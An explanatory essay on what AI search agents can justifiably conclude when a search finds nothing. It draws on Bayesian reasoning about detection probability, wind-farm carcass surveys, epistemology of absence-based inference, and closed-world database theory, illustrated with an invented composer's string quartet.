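# When a Failed AI Search Shows That Something Does Not Exist

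## Four conclusions an agent can draw from an empty search

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by calling a search tool, reading the results and searching again if needed. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and chatbots increasingly work this way. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbot platforms. The share of prompts that led to a web search had risen over time on all four.

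When a search turns up no answer, the agent can report that it looked and found nothing. It can also tell the user that the thing does not exist, that the question rests on a mistake, or that the question has no answer. These stronger claims are about the world, not just the search, so they can be false even when the agent searched carefully and described its results correctly. A user who reads that no such work exists will probably stop looking for it, so it matters whether the agent had grounds for the claim.

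### How a search agent works

The agent writes a query, a short string of search words, and the search tool compares it with an index, a stored collection of documents. The tool cannot find a document outside the index, even if it is on the web. The retriever, the part of the tool that makes this comparison, ranks the indexed documents and returns the top few. Some retrievers rank by the words that the query and document share. Others convert both into vectors (long lists of numbers that represent meaning) and pick the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's.

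An agent searching the live web usually relies on two services. As Hua and Xiao (2026) describe in *Semantics Delivery Network*, a search service takes the query and returns ranked addresses with short snippets, and a separate reader program fetches the pages and strips out menus and other clutter. The reading step can fail too. When Hua and Xiao ran 1,430 search results through one commercial page reader, at most 75% yielded usable text.

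*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) models the agent's next decision as a choice between searching again, which adds the new documents to its history, and answering, which ends the process. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes an agent that first writes out what information is still missing, turns that into a query, and repeats these steps until it judges that it has enough. A prompt in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) tells the model to prefer short keyword queries, browse the current ranking before rewriting the query, open promising documents, and stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

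A rule like that applies when the search succeeds. If the agent never finds the evidence, it has to judge for itself when it has looked long enough, unless a cap on the number of searches stops it first. That judgment may be unreliable. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that in an evaluation called SeekBench, search agents trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs.

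Products also differ a good deal in how much material is behind an answer. Amani and colleagues counted the queries and results in their donated conversations. The averages below are per prompt and cover only prompts with recorded web queries.

| Platform | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Results per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | 14.06 | 43.24 |
| Claude | 1.80 | 9.19 | 16.61 |
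| Grok | 4.55 | 8.95 | 40.68 |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 5.46 | 14.37 |

An agent's report that it "searched and found nothing" is typically based on between 14 and 43 addresses, and the agent may not have opened all of them. Platforms also draw on different parts of the web. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. If the only trace of something is a forum thread, a search could find it on one platform and miss it on another.

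The agent's own rewording also affects what a search finds. In the same data, the agent made its queries more specific from one round to the next by adding names, dates and places. This usually helps, but a wrong guess at a name or a year would steer the search away from the right documents.

### Why a miss looks like a hit

Most search tools return a fixed number of top-ranked results, whether or not any of them answers the question. Unlike a request for a web page by its exact address, which returns either the page or an error, such a search doesn't show whether the answer is missing. Hua and Xiao point out that missing evidence therefore has to be estimated. Some tools, such as a library catalogue that requires an exact match, can return zero entries. But an agent searching the open web will nearly always get results, so an "empty" search here means one whose results contain no answer.

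Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, made such misses on purpose by deleting the answers from an index of Wikipedia passages. The tool still returned its usual few passages per query. Every agent they tested gave wrong answers to a large share of the questions, and 65% of those wrong answers copied a phrase from one of the irrelevant passages. An agent therefore has to notice that a search was empty before it can draw any conclusion from it.

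### One question, four conclusions

Suppose a user asks when the second string quartet by Maren Holtby, a composer invented for this example, was first performed. The agent runs three queries and gets thirty results, including a short biography that mentions a first quartet, a festival page with a partial list of her chamber music, and a programme note that gives the premiere date of a different composer's second quartet. A careless agent copies that date, but a more careful one sees that none of the results answers the question and can then draw four kinds of conclusion.

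The most modest conclusion is a **not-found report**, which describes only the search: "I ran three searches, read the biography and the festival page, and found no date for the premiere." For this to be true, the agent must have run those searches and read those pages, and the date must not be in them. Its truth doesn't depend on any facts about Holtby's life, so the report would still be true if the date turned up tomorrow in a newspaper archive.

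A **no-such-entity claim** denies that a person, work, record or other thing exists, as in "Holtby did not write a second string quartet." This is true only if there is no such work under any title. Catalogues might list the quartet by its opus number or as "Four Nocturnes for Strings", so a search for "second string quartet" could miss it. To justify the claim, the agent needs a source that would list the quartet if it existed, such as a complete catalogue of her works.

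A **false-premise claim** is a statement that something the question takes for granted is untrue. The user has assumed that the quartet premiered, so the agent might answer, "The quartet exists, but nobody has ever performed it." That is true if no performance took place. A no-such-entity claim also denies a premise, since the user has assumed that the quartet exists, but it is useful to keep the two labels separate because the claims need different sources. A catalogue of works could show whether Holtby wrote the quartet without showing whether anyone performed it.

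An agent making a **no-answer claim** accepts that the question is sound (there is a quartet and it did have a premiere) but concludes that it has no answer, or none that anyone has recorded. "There is no known date" could mean three quite different things, and the agent should specify which.

- *Nobody knows.* The premiere took place on some particular day, and no surviving document or living memory fixes which. This is a negative about every archive and every person who might remember, and a web search reaches very few of them. Realistically the agent would need a specialist who had gone through the papers and concluded that the date is lost.
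- *Nobody has published it.* The cellist's family may have the printed programme in a drawer. This claim is weaker, and more useful to the user, who can write to the family. It still covers everything in print, including newspapers that no one has digitised.
- *There is no fact of the matter.* The players ran through the piece for friends in March, broadcast two of its movements in June, and gave the whole of it, revised, the following year. Which of these was the "first performance" depends on what one counts, and no further digging would settle it. An agent cannot get this from an empty search at all, since it takes detailed knowledge of what happened.

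The thirty results fit every one of these situations. They also fit a more ordinary one, in which the date is in a published biography that the index lacks or on a page that the retriever ranked just below the cut-off. Without more information about Holtby or the sources it searched, the agent can justify only the not-found report.

### Silence and contrary evidence

Suppose the agent had instead found a letter in which Holtby tells her publisher that she has given up on a second quartet and will not return to it. This is contrary evidence, meaning a source that contradicts what the question assumes. The user can assess it like any other testimony by asking who wrote it, when, and whether she later changed her mind. An empty search gives the user no testimony to assess, so its value as evidence depends on how the search was done, and above all on how likely it was to find the quartet if it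 existed.

Ordinary wording doesn't distinguish evidence that something doesn't exist from a failure to find it. A reader who sees "There is no evidence that Holtby wrote a second quartet" can't tell whether the agent found a scholar's considered denial or ran three queries that found nothing.

Goranson (2014), in *completing "absence of evidence"*, traced the well-known saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to a December 1895 article on boulders in England, in which the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited the remark to his colleague Dugald Bell. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, recounts that Carl Sagan and Ann Druyan popularised it a century later by including it in a list of logical and rhetorical fallacies.

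Some good examples support the saying. Palaeontologists thought the coelacanth, a fish missing from the fossil record since the Cretaceous, was extinct until someone caught a live one off South Africa in 1938. As a general rule, though, the saying is too strong, and Bell himself did not keep to it. In 1897 he argued that the sea had never covered a certain stretch of land, because it would have left traces "in innumerable localities all over the country" and had not. Brewer uses the episode to show that the saying leaves out a condition, which is that silence counts for a good deal only when the evidence ought to have turned up. How much it should count in a given case is a question of probability.

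People can also mistake a failure to find something for evidence that it exists. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), a blog post, opens with the example of Earl Warren, a Californian politician who told a congressional hearing in 1942 that the lack of any sabotage by Japanese-Americans was an ominous sign.

### Over-closure and under-closure

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors an agent can make when a search finds nothing. Over-closure is concluding "no" from material that does not fully cover the question. Under-closure is answering "unknown" when a complete source justifies "no".

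In their own example, a user asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The agent sees a list of titles, and none contains the phrase. The right answer is "unknown" if the list is the top twenty hits of a keyword search, but "no" if the same titles make up the official index of the whole conference. If they make up the official index of the main track only, the answer is again "unknown", because the list is complete only for a narrower question than the user's.

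The harm from each error is easiest to see with a list of contraindications, the conditions under which a patient should not take a drug. An agent commits over-closure if it retrieves only an excerpt of the label, does not see the patient's condition there, and declares the drug safe for her. She may then take something that harms her. With the quartet, the harm is smaller but similar. The user drops a real work from a catalogue, and the next person to consult it repeats the mistake. Over-closure is hard to catch afterwards because it removes the reason to keep looking.

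Under-closure wastes information the agent already has. A patient goes without a drug she could have taken, or someone never applies for a grant even though nothing on the complete list of exclusions bars them. It can also be dangerous. In an example from *ClosureBench* (2026), a software service may go live only with an approval, and the complete record of approvals has none for Service F. Service F is therefore not allowed to go live. When language models get this wrong, they commonly answer "unknown", which someone in a hurry could take as permission to go ahead.

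Abstention means declining to give an answer, for instance by replying "unknown". It is the right response when the material leaves the question open, but it becomes under-closure when the material settles the question. Min and colleagues observe that an agent that always abstains fails whenever the source is complete, while one that always answers "no" fails whenever the source is incomplete. A bare "unknown" is also less informative than a not-found report, because it omits where the agent looked.

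## Theory: how far a failed search should lower belief

An agent that searches for Maren Holtby's second string quartet and finds no trace of it should become less confident that the quartet exists. How much less depends on how likely the quartet was to exist before the search, and on how likely the search was to find it if it existed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two probabilities.

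### The formula

Let p be the prior probability, the agent's estimate before the search of how likely the quartet is to exist. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found the quartet if it existed. Assume for now that there are no false finds, so a search for a quartet that doesn't exist always finds nothing.

An empty search can then come about in two ways. Either the quartet exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no quartet, which has probability 1 − p. The belief that remains after the failed search is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

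p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the prior probability that a quartet exists is 50%, and the search would find an existing quartet nine times in ten. The probability that the quartet exists but the search misses it is 0.05, and the probability that it does not exist is 0.5, so a failed search lowers belief to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Other priors and detection rates give quite different results.

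| Belief before the search (p) | Detection probability (d) | Belief after the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 41% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 47% |

The first and last rows describe the same good search. When it fails, an agent that began undecided becomes nearly sure that the quartet doesn't exist, but an agent that began fairly sure it did ends up about evenly split.

The arithmetic is simpler in odds, the probability that the quartet exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. A failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − d. If the agent's belief that the quartet exists must fall to 5% before it says "there is no such quartet", the search needs a d of about 0.95 when the belief starts at 50%, and more than 0.99 when it starts at 90%.

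Chandradevan and colleagues found that search agents often copy a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage, so the assumption of no false finds is generous. False finds make an empty search less informative. If the agent would wrongly report a find in 20% of cases where no quartet exists, a failed search with a d of 0.3 lowers a belief of 50% to 47%, compared with 41% under the formula above. If the agent were equally likely to report a find whether or not a quartet existed, an empty search would not change the belief.

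### Why a small drop still counts as evidence

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, used the same theorem to argue that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. By "evidence of absence" he means any observation that makes the thing's existence less probable. He shows that a failed search meets this definition on three assumptions:

- The searcher isn't already certain that the thing exists.
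- The evidence sought is genuine, meaning that it is more likely to turn up if the thing exists than if it doesn't.
- The searcher takes all relevant background knowledge into account.

In one of his examples, the lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited recently. But if a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying there, the snow would have no tracks either way, so their absence is no longer evidence. An agent has the same problem when a website blocks search crawlers, because the site's pages are missing from the index whether or not they mention the quartet.

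The second assumption also fails if nobody looks. Someone who never checks the snow will see no tracks, whether or not a bear has passed. Stephens applies this to medicine, where the lack of evidence for a drug's harmful side effects isn't even slight evidence that the drug is safe if researchers haven't looked for them. An agent that answers from memory without calling its search tool hasn't looked either, and it hasn't looked at any page that it tried to open but couldn't read.

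Stephens's argument shows that a failed search should lower any prior below 100%. He acknowledges that it doesn't establish by how much, and that other evidence may outweigh the failed search. A defender of the old saying could therefore reply that the effect can be too small to matter, since it shrinks as d does. With a d of 0.01, a failed search lowers a belief of 50% to 49.7%. The search still counts as evidence of absence by Stephens's definition, but nobody would change a decision because of so small a fall.

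Fossils are the usual illustration, and Stephens notes that Sober (2009) had already used probability to analyze absent evidence in the fossil case. A single fossil can prove that a species existed, but if hardly any of its members ever became fossils, failing to find one is only weak evidence that it didn't. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence sounds right in such cases because finding a fossil would change our beliefs far more than failing to find one does.

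Brewer objects that the probabilistic account doesn't fit how scientists of the deep past work, since they appeal to missing evidence even though they seldom strongly expected to find any. On Brewer's alternative, the "Pragmatic View", such appeals are warranted because they give researchers a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions connected with the main one. An agent could likewise treat an empty search as a reason to check whether the quartet has another title or whether the index holds any list of Holtby's works. This justifies further investigation, but whether the agent can deny that the quartet exists still depends on how far its belief has fallen.

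### Four stages at which a search can fail

A single figure for d does not show where the search is weak. For the agent to find the quartet, someone must have recorded its existence, the index must contain that record, the retriever must return it among the top results, and the agent must recognise it. The value of d is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding.

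The values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95 are illustrative, and measured miss rates come later. Their product, d, is 0.479 even though none of them looks bad alone, so the search would miss an existing quartet slightly more often than it would find it. A failed search would therefore lower a prior of 50% only to 34%.

Running more queries improves only the retriever's stage. Even if it made retrieval perfect, d would rise only to 0.684 and belief would fall only to 24%. If the record isn't in the index, no query will find it, and the agent would have to search somewhere else, such as a library catalogue or a newspaper archive. If that also closed the gap in the index completely, belief could fall to 13%. The remaining doubt would come from the chance that nobody recorded the quartet or that the agent misread the record.

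Repeating the search doesn't reliably make retrieval perfect either. If each query had an independent 70% chance of finding an indexed record, three queries would find it 97% of the time. But an agent's queries tend to resemble one another because each usually refines the one before, so a mistake in the first can easily survive into the third. For example, all three may fail if the record lists the quartet under another title.

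Biologists who search the same ground repeatedly for dead animals face a similar problem, because a carcass missed the first time is harder to find than a fresh one. *Evidence of Absence (v2.0) Software User Guide* (Dalthorp, Huso and Dail, 2017), a manual for estimating how many birds and bats die at wind farms, includes a factor k that lowers searchers' effectiveness with each successive search. The table below borrows this idea and sets k at one half, so the second query has a 35% chance of finding a record that the first one missed, and the third has half that chance.

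| Queries | Chance that the retriever returns the record | d | Belief after failure, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.479 | 34% |
| Three similar ones (k = ½) | 0.84 | 0.574 | 30% |
| Three independent ones | 0.97 | 0.666 | 25% |
| Perfect retrieval | 1.00 | 0.684 | 24% |

With k at one half, the chance of retrieving the record stays below 87%, however many queries the agent runs. A long list of failed queries can therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, and an agent gains more by changing its approach, such as by searching for the players who might have given the premiere.

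### "I would have heard about it by now"

People make the same inference without any figures when they dismiss a rumour because it hasn't been in the news. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, whose work on this habit includes the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), proposes five conditions that together make the inference reliable enough to yield knowledge when its conclusion is true. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* explains them with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it because she has seen nothing about it in the papers.

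- *Source existence.* Some person or organisation is disposed to report such things. Here it is the national newspapers.
- *Reliable coverage.* At least one such source reliably uncovers and publishes this kind of news.
- *Sufficient interval.* Enough time has passed for the source to find out and report.
- *Silence.* Victoria has come across no such report.
- *Receptivity.* She would have come across a report if there had been one. Her internet connection is working, for example.

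For a search agent, silence means that the search returns nothing. The first two conditions concern whether anyone recorded the quartet, and receptivity covers the index, the retriever and the agent's own reading. The interval adds time, which the four-stage product leaves out. For a search about last night's premiere, d may be close to zero this morning and high next month, even though the agent runs exactly the same queries.

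In the paper's second example, the inference fails. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears a co-worker say that the police keep pulling over Black drivers for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects this because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The co-worker is right, but racial injustice has kept the story from reaching Jim. Jim reasons the same way Victoria does, but he is wrong to expect his newspaper to cover police conduct as reliably as she expects hers to cover a war. An agent could make the same mistake by assuming that an index with excellent coverage of famous composers must also cover obscure ones well.

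Goldberg also separates knowledge, which requires the five conditions to hold, from justified belief, which requires the person to be sensitive to whatever makes those conditions likely to hold. On this view, an agent that denies the quartet's existence after three queries might be right but unjustified, because it had no evidence of how well its sources covered composers like Holtby.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, combine the first three conditions into one, which they call epistemic coverage. Roughly, for a high proportion of claims in some field, a person who relies on a source has evidence for a claim if and only if it is true. They argue that, given such coverage, a person without enough evidence to justify believing a claim is justified in believing it is false. This conclusion is much stronger than Stephens's, which is only that belief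 should fall, and it requires a much better source. An official register might meet the standard within its own scope, but a few results from the open web hardly ever will.

### Measuring detection when a survey finds nothing

Wildlife biologists have gone further than most in estimating d. At a wind farm, searchers walk the ground beneath the turbines and count the carcasses of birds and bats. If they find no dead eagles, it may be that no eagles died, or that several died and were not found. Dalthorp and colleagues list four ways a death can go uncounted: the searchers may overlook the carcass, a scavenger may remove it before they arrive, it may fall outside the searched area, or the animal may die outside the monitored period.

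To find out how often searches miss a carcass, researchers place carcasses at known spots. They record how long each one lasts and how many of the remaining ones the search team finds. Huso (2016) describes these trials as independent of the real searches and run in parallel with them. A model combines the results with the search schedule and the share of carcasses expected to land where people look. It produces an overall detection probability, which the biologists call g and which corresponds to d.

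When searchers find carcasses, dividing the count by g gives a rough estimate of the number of deaths. Six carcasses at a g of 0.3 suggest about twenty deaths. But a count of zero gives an estimate of zero whatever the value of g, so a very poor search looks as reassuring as a thorough one. Dalthorp and colleagues therefore use Bayes' theorem to assign a probability to every possible number of deaths, which lets them give an upper bound, such as "we are 95% sure that no more than this many animals died".

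What a failed search shows depends heavily on g, the chance of detecting each dead eagle. If five eagles die and each is detected independently, searchers will find none of them 44% of the time when g is 0.15, but only 5% of the time when g is 0.45. If every possible number of deaths was considered equally likely before the search, finding no carcasses gives a 95% upper bound of 18 deaths when g is 0.15 and 5 when g is 0.45.

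Those two values of g come from Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed*. They found that the upper bound clearly depended on the analyst's choice of prior when g was below about 0.15, but that the choice made very little difference when g was above about 0.45. So if a search is weak enough, the conclusion mostly reflects what the analyst believed beforehand.

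Huso and colleagues applied the method to Foote Creek Rim, a real site where searchers had found no dead raptors (birds of prey). They report that searchers covered half of the turbines once every 28 days for a year. If deaths were spread evenly, about half of the carcasses would have fallen where nobody looked, which alone would limit g to about 0.5.

Long periods of monitoring can also be misleading. USGS's *Some approaches to accounting for incidental carcass discoveries in non-monitored years* describes a plan with formal searches in the first year, which reach a g of 0.15, and none in the next four. If equal numbers of animals die each year, the formal searches have a g of only 0.03 for the whole period. Maintenance crews may find some carcasses by chance, but finding none in formal searches over the five years would still be very weak evidence that no animals died.

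Anyone who operates a search agent could borrow the method by taking 100 works by minor composers from a printed catalogue, asking the agent to find each one, and counting its successes. With the illustrative values above, it would find about 53, since 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 is 0.532. The test doesn't cover works that nobody recorded, because every test item comes from a catalogue. Similarly, researchers in field trials place the test carcasses inside the searched area, so they must estimate separately how many carcasses fall outside it.

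The test items also have to resemble the real target. Hallingstad (2023) notes that most studies have used pen-raised game birds and other substitutes to estimate how long raptor carcasses last, although game birds consistently disappear sooner. Such a trial tends to make raptors seem harder to detect than they are. Testing an agent on Beethoven quartets would cause the opposite error, giving a d that is too high for Holtby.

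The size of an index is also a poor guide to its coverage. Dalthorp and colleagues stress that spatial coverage is the fraction of carcasses that land in the searched area, which may be very different from the fraction of the ground searched. An index of billions of pages can likewise have poor coverage of string quartets if the documents that mention them are in archives that aren't online.

### The user's question is evidence too

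A user's question is itself evidence that the thing they ask about exists. Someone who asks when Holtby's second quartet premiered has probably seen it in a concert programme or heard a musician mention it. If p starts at 50%, and people are nine times as likely to ask this about a real quartet as about an imaginary one, the question raises p to 90%. A failed search with a d of 0.9 then lowers p to 47%. If the four-stage search fails instead, with its d of 0.479, p falls only to 82%, and it would be unreasonable to tell the user that the quartet doesn't exist.

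In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend flatly denied it, saying that he would have heard. But the decline had received relatively little news coverage, so not having heard of it was weak evidence against it, and the friend let that evidence override what an informed person had just told him. An agent risks the same error when it contradicts a user about a recent event, as happened with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

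How much a question should raise p depends on its source. A historian's question that quotes a manuscript's shelfmark should raise p far more than a student's question about a title from another chatbot, which may have made it up. If examiners invent half of the works in a test and ask about real and invented works in the same way, their questions should not raise p at all.

### When nobody knows d

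If an agent has no idea what d is, it knows only that a failed search shouldn't raise its belief. From a prior of 50%, the formula allows any result from 50% down to zero. The agent could treat every value of d between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is equivalent to using the average, 0.5, and lowers its belief to 33%, but that figure rests on an assumption about the search rather than a measurement.

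Not knowing d matters more as searches accumulate. If ten independent searches each have a known d of 0.5 and all fail, a belief of 50% drops to 0.1%. If d is the same for all ten but equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the belief drops only to about 8%. In that case, each failure makes it more likely both that the searches are bad at finding this sort of thing and that the thing isn't there.

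A user may know what a source leaves out even when the agent doesn't. A librarian who knows that the festival's website omits everything before 1990 can disregard the agent's failure to find an older quartet there, but only if the agent has said that it relied on that website.

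## Theory: sources complete enough to justify a no

A detection probability is hard to estimate on the open web, but much easier to estimate for a source compiled to list everything of a certain kind, such as a university's student register or a conference's official programme. An agent that finds nothing there may be able to answer "no" after a single lookup. In the 1970s, computer scientists working on databases studied when such an answer is legitimate.

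### What a gap in a database means

In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) distinguished two ways of answering a question from a database. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement is false if it neither appears in the database nor follows from it. Under the open-world assumption, such a statement is unknown unless the database contains or implies its negation.

His example of a closed world is an airline database, which, like a timetable, lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse can conclude that the flight doesn't connect those cities.

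An encyclopedia is different, because nobody expects it to contain every fact about its subjects. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) give the example of a small database entry that lists Marie Curie as a Polish citizen. If asked whether she was also an Australian citizen, a system would answer "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption. Here "no" happens to be right, but the closed-world assumption would also deny her French citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which the entry omits.

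The open-world assumption avoids such mistakes, but it makes ordinary questions hard to answer. In another of Reiter's examples, a database of who teaches whom covers four teachers and three students and lists four pairs. Two of the teachers aren't paired with student B. An open-world system asked who doesn't teach B names nobody, because the database has no entry ruling those two out. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter the other eight pairs as explicit negatives, and in a realistic database the negatives would far outnumber the positives. The closed-world assumption removes that work, but Reiter warns that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". A school unsure whether one teacher taught a certain student couldn't leave the pair out and still treat every gap as a "no".

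Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described a procedure for drawing such negative conclusions, in which a program may infer that a statement is false if every possible proof of it fails. Clark showed that every conclusion reached this way also follows from a "completed" version of the database. Roughly, this version adds that the listed flights are the only flights and that different names refer to different things.

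A search agent can't assume either addition. Its results may be only part of what exists, and Maren Holtby's second quartet may appear under another title, such as "Four Nocturnes for Strings". The procedure also requires every possible proof to fail, but an agent that stops after three queries has seen only three attempts fail.

The closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction. Suppose a biography states that the quartet premiered in either Vienna or Prague. The agent can't prove that it was either city, so it would deny both and contradict the biography. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, a restricted type of statement that excludes such either-or claims.

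### Complete for one scope only

Most sources fall between a timetable and an encyclopedia. Razniewski and colleagues describe databases in which some parts are closed and the rest are open. A *completeness assertion* marks a closed part, for example by stating that the database lists everyone whom Curie advised. Louis de Broglie isn't listed, so it follows that she didn't advise him. Her awards, in the same entry, can remain open, and the database in the example lists only two of the 37. Some websites make similar assertions. The film database IMDb, for example, marks certain cast lists as complete.

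Min and colleagues give a rule for applying such assertions to questions. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the evidence covers. If nothing in the evidence supports a "yes", its silence justifies "no" only when two conditions hold:

- The evidence is complete for S(E).
- S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that everything the question asks about lies within S(E).

If either condition fails, the answer is "unknown". The comparison depends on meaning, so the word "complete" at the top of a page isn't enough to decide it. Each invented source in the table below is complete for its own scope, but not finding something in it still doesn't justify a "no".

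| Where the scopes differ | What the source lists | Question | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Every concert at a festival since 1990 | Has the festival ever programmed Holtby? | A concert in 1984 |
| Population | Every side effect seen in a drug's trials on adults | Has any trial of the drug recorded a seizure? | A seizure in a trial on children |
| Attribute | Every member of a parliament, with party and district | Has any member worked as a doctor? | A former doctor, since the list omits past jobs |
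| Collection | Every work that one publisher has issued | Did Holtby write a second quartet? | A quartet from another publisher, or one in manuscript |

The attribute mismatch is probably the easiest to overlook, because the list does include every member of parliament. In the other rows, the list is missing something that the reader could at least imagine finding on it.

A source may cover more than the question asks. A list of every concert in the festival's history would justify a "no" about just 1984. Complete sources can also cover a question together when none of them covers it alone. For example, an agent can combine the index of a conference's main track with the indexes of all its other tracks.

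The scope also needs a clear boundary. Razniewski and colleagues point out that nobody could write a complete list of Albert Einstein's hobbies, because it isn't clear whether going for a walk counts. A catalogue of string quartets has the same problem if its compilers left out arrangements but the user counts them as quartets.

### Signs that a list is complete

Most lists come with no statement that they are complete, so an agent may have to infer whether anything is missing. Razniewski and colleagues consider counts the most direct evidence. If a reliable text states that 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and a database lists 218 winners, the list is complete as long as its entries are correct. If the database lists 200, the agent knows that 18 are missing but not who they are.

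Another method compares two lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose one catalogue contains 80 string quartets by minor composers and another contains 50, of which 40 are also in the first. The first catalogue has 80% of the works in the second, which suggests that it has about 80% of all such works, or 80 out of about 100. This assumes that the compilers worked independently. If the second compiler copied from the first, the overlap makes both catalogues look more complete than they are.

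Programs can also predict completeness from weaker signs, such as whether an entry has stopped changing or whether its subject is famous. The survey describes a system that combined several of these signs and was tested on ten kinds of fact. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was between 90% and 100% for every kind except spouses. It was hard to predict whether the database was missing someone's husband or wife.

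A text's wording is weaker evidence that it is complete. A sentence saying that Curie "brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school" suggests that she had no other daughters but doesn't rule it out. Programs trained to detect whether a text named everyone or everything relevant had F1 scores of only 45% to 75%.

### Agents that record where their information is complete

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built a softbot (short for "software robot") that carried out tasks by running UNIX commands. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how the softbot kept facts in one store and recorded in another where those facts were complete.

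The UNIX command `ls -a` lists every file in a folder. After running it, the softbot put the files in the first store and noted in the second that its list for this folder was complete. When it later needed to know whether a certain file was there, it followed these steps:

1. Look for the fact in the first store, and use the recorded answer if there is one.
2. If there is none, check whether the second store marks this part of the information as complete.
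3. If it does, treat the fact as false. Otherwise, treat it as unknown.

The softbot also had to update the second store as things changed. Suppose it had the size of every file in a folder and then compressed one of them. The new size was unknown, so the softbot's information about sizes was no longer complete, although its list of names still was. Moving a file of unknown size into the folder had the same effect, but moving a file out left the information complete.

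The softbot also used these records to decide when to stop looking. Golden and colleagues give the example of searching for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco under $80. The airline can give complete information about its own flights, so if it has no such fare, the search is over. A softbot with no record that this information is complete would go on to contact travel agents, and might call the same one several times because it appears in several directories.

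Golden and colleagues tested the softbot on two sets of file-handling problems, with and without its completeness records.

| Problems | Completeness records | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | Yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22, of which 13 solvable | No | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | Yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14, all solvable | No | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

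Without the records, the softbot executed about 13 times as many steps on the first set, but only about 2.5 times as many on the second. It reached the 100-second limit on nine problems across the two sets, but with the records it finished them all. The first set included nine problems with no solution, and Golden and colleagues report that on unachievable goals the softbot without records kept searching for something that wasn't there. A search agent that never finds its answer is in a similar position, and a complete source would give it a reason to stop.

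In *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas later developed the idea into a more general inference method, with robotics in mind. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* mentions a related planner that ran Writer's Aid, a program that found and downloaded papers for authors while they wrote.

*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a person's claims. It studies how an agent should respond to a correction that may be wrong, using ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. The agent denies that an object is in a container only if it has inspected the container, received a complete list of the contents, and found that the object isn't on it.

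In one run, the simulated user says that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent goes to the cabinet and finds it closed, which is no evidence either way. It then opens the cabinet, reads that it contains a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim, but doesn't conclude that there is no saltshaker in the house. A search agent that has read a result's title and snippet but not opened the page is like the agent at the closed cabinet, because it hasn't yet checked the contents.

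The agent judged all 972 corrections accurately when it checked them this way. Cheng and colleagues don't present this as an advantage over other methods, because the simulation guarantees complete lists and a policy of always checking did equally well. They also tested a version that could save effort by relying on where objects usually are. It checked less but made four factual errors in each of two test sets, for an accuracy of just under 99%. Neither version was tested with a camera that might miss a saltshaker behind a plate. A web search is even less reliable, because ten results don't list everything on the web.

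### Contrary evidence and impossibility

An agent without a complete source can still justify a "no" if it finds contrary evidence. Sometimes a source states the negative, like the letter in which Holtby tells her publisher that she has given up on a second quartet. Editors of Wikidata, a collaborative database of more than 100 million items, can record that a person has no children, as they have for Angela Merkel. But Razniewski and colleagues counted only about 20,600 such "no value" statements. The number of true negatives is practically endless, so people write down only the ones that seem interesting, such as the fact that Stephen Hawking never won a Nobel Prize. An agent is therefore unlikely to find an explicit denial of an obscure quartet, and it can infer little from the lack of one about whether the quartet exists.

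More often, contrary evidence is a positive fact that rules out the one in question. Since a person has only one birthplace, a record that Curie was born in Warsaw shows that she wasn't born in Paris. Likewise, if a question assumes that the quartet premiered in Vienna, a review of its premiere in Prague contradicts that assumption.

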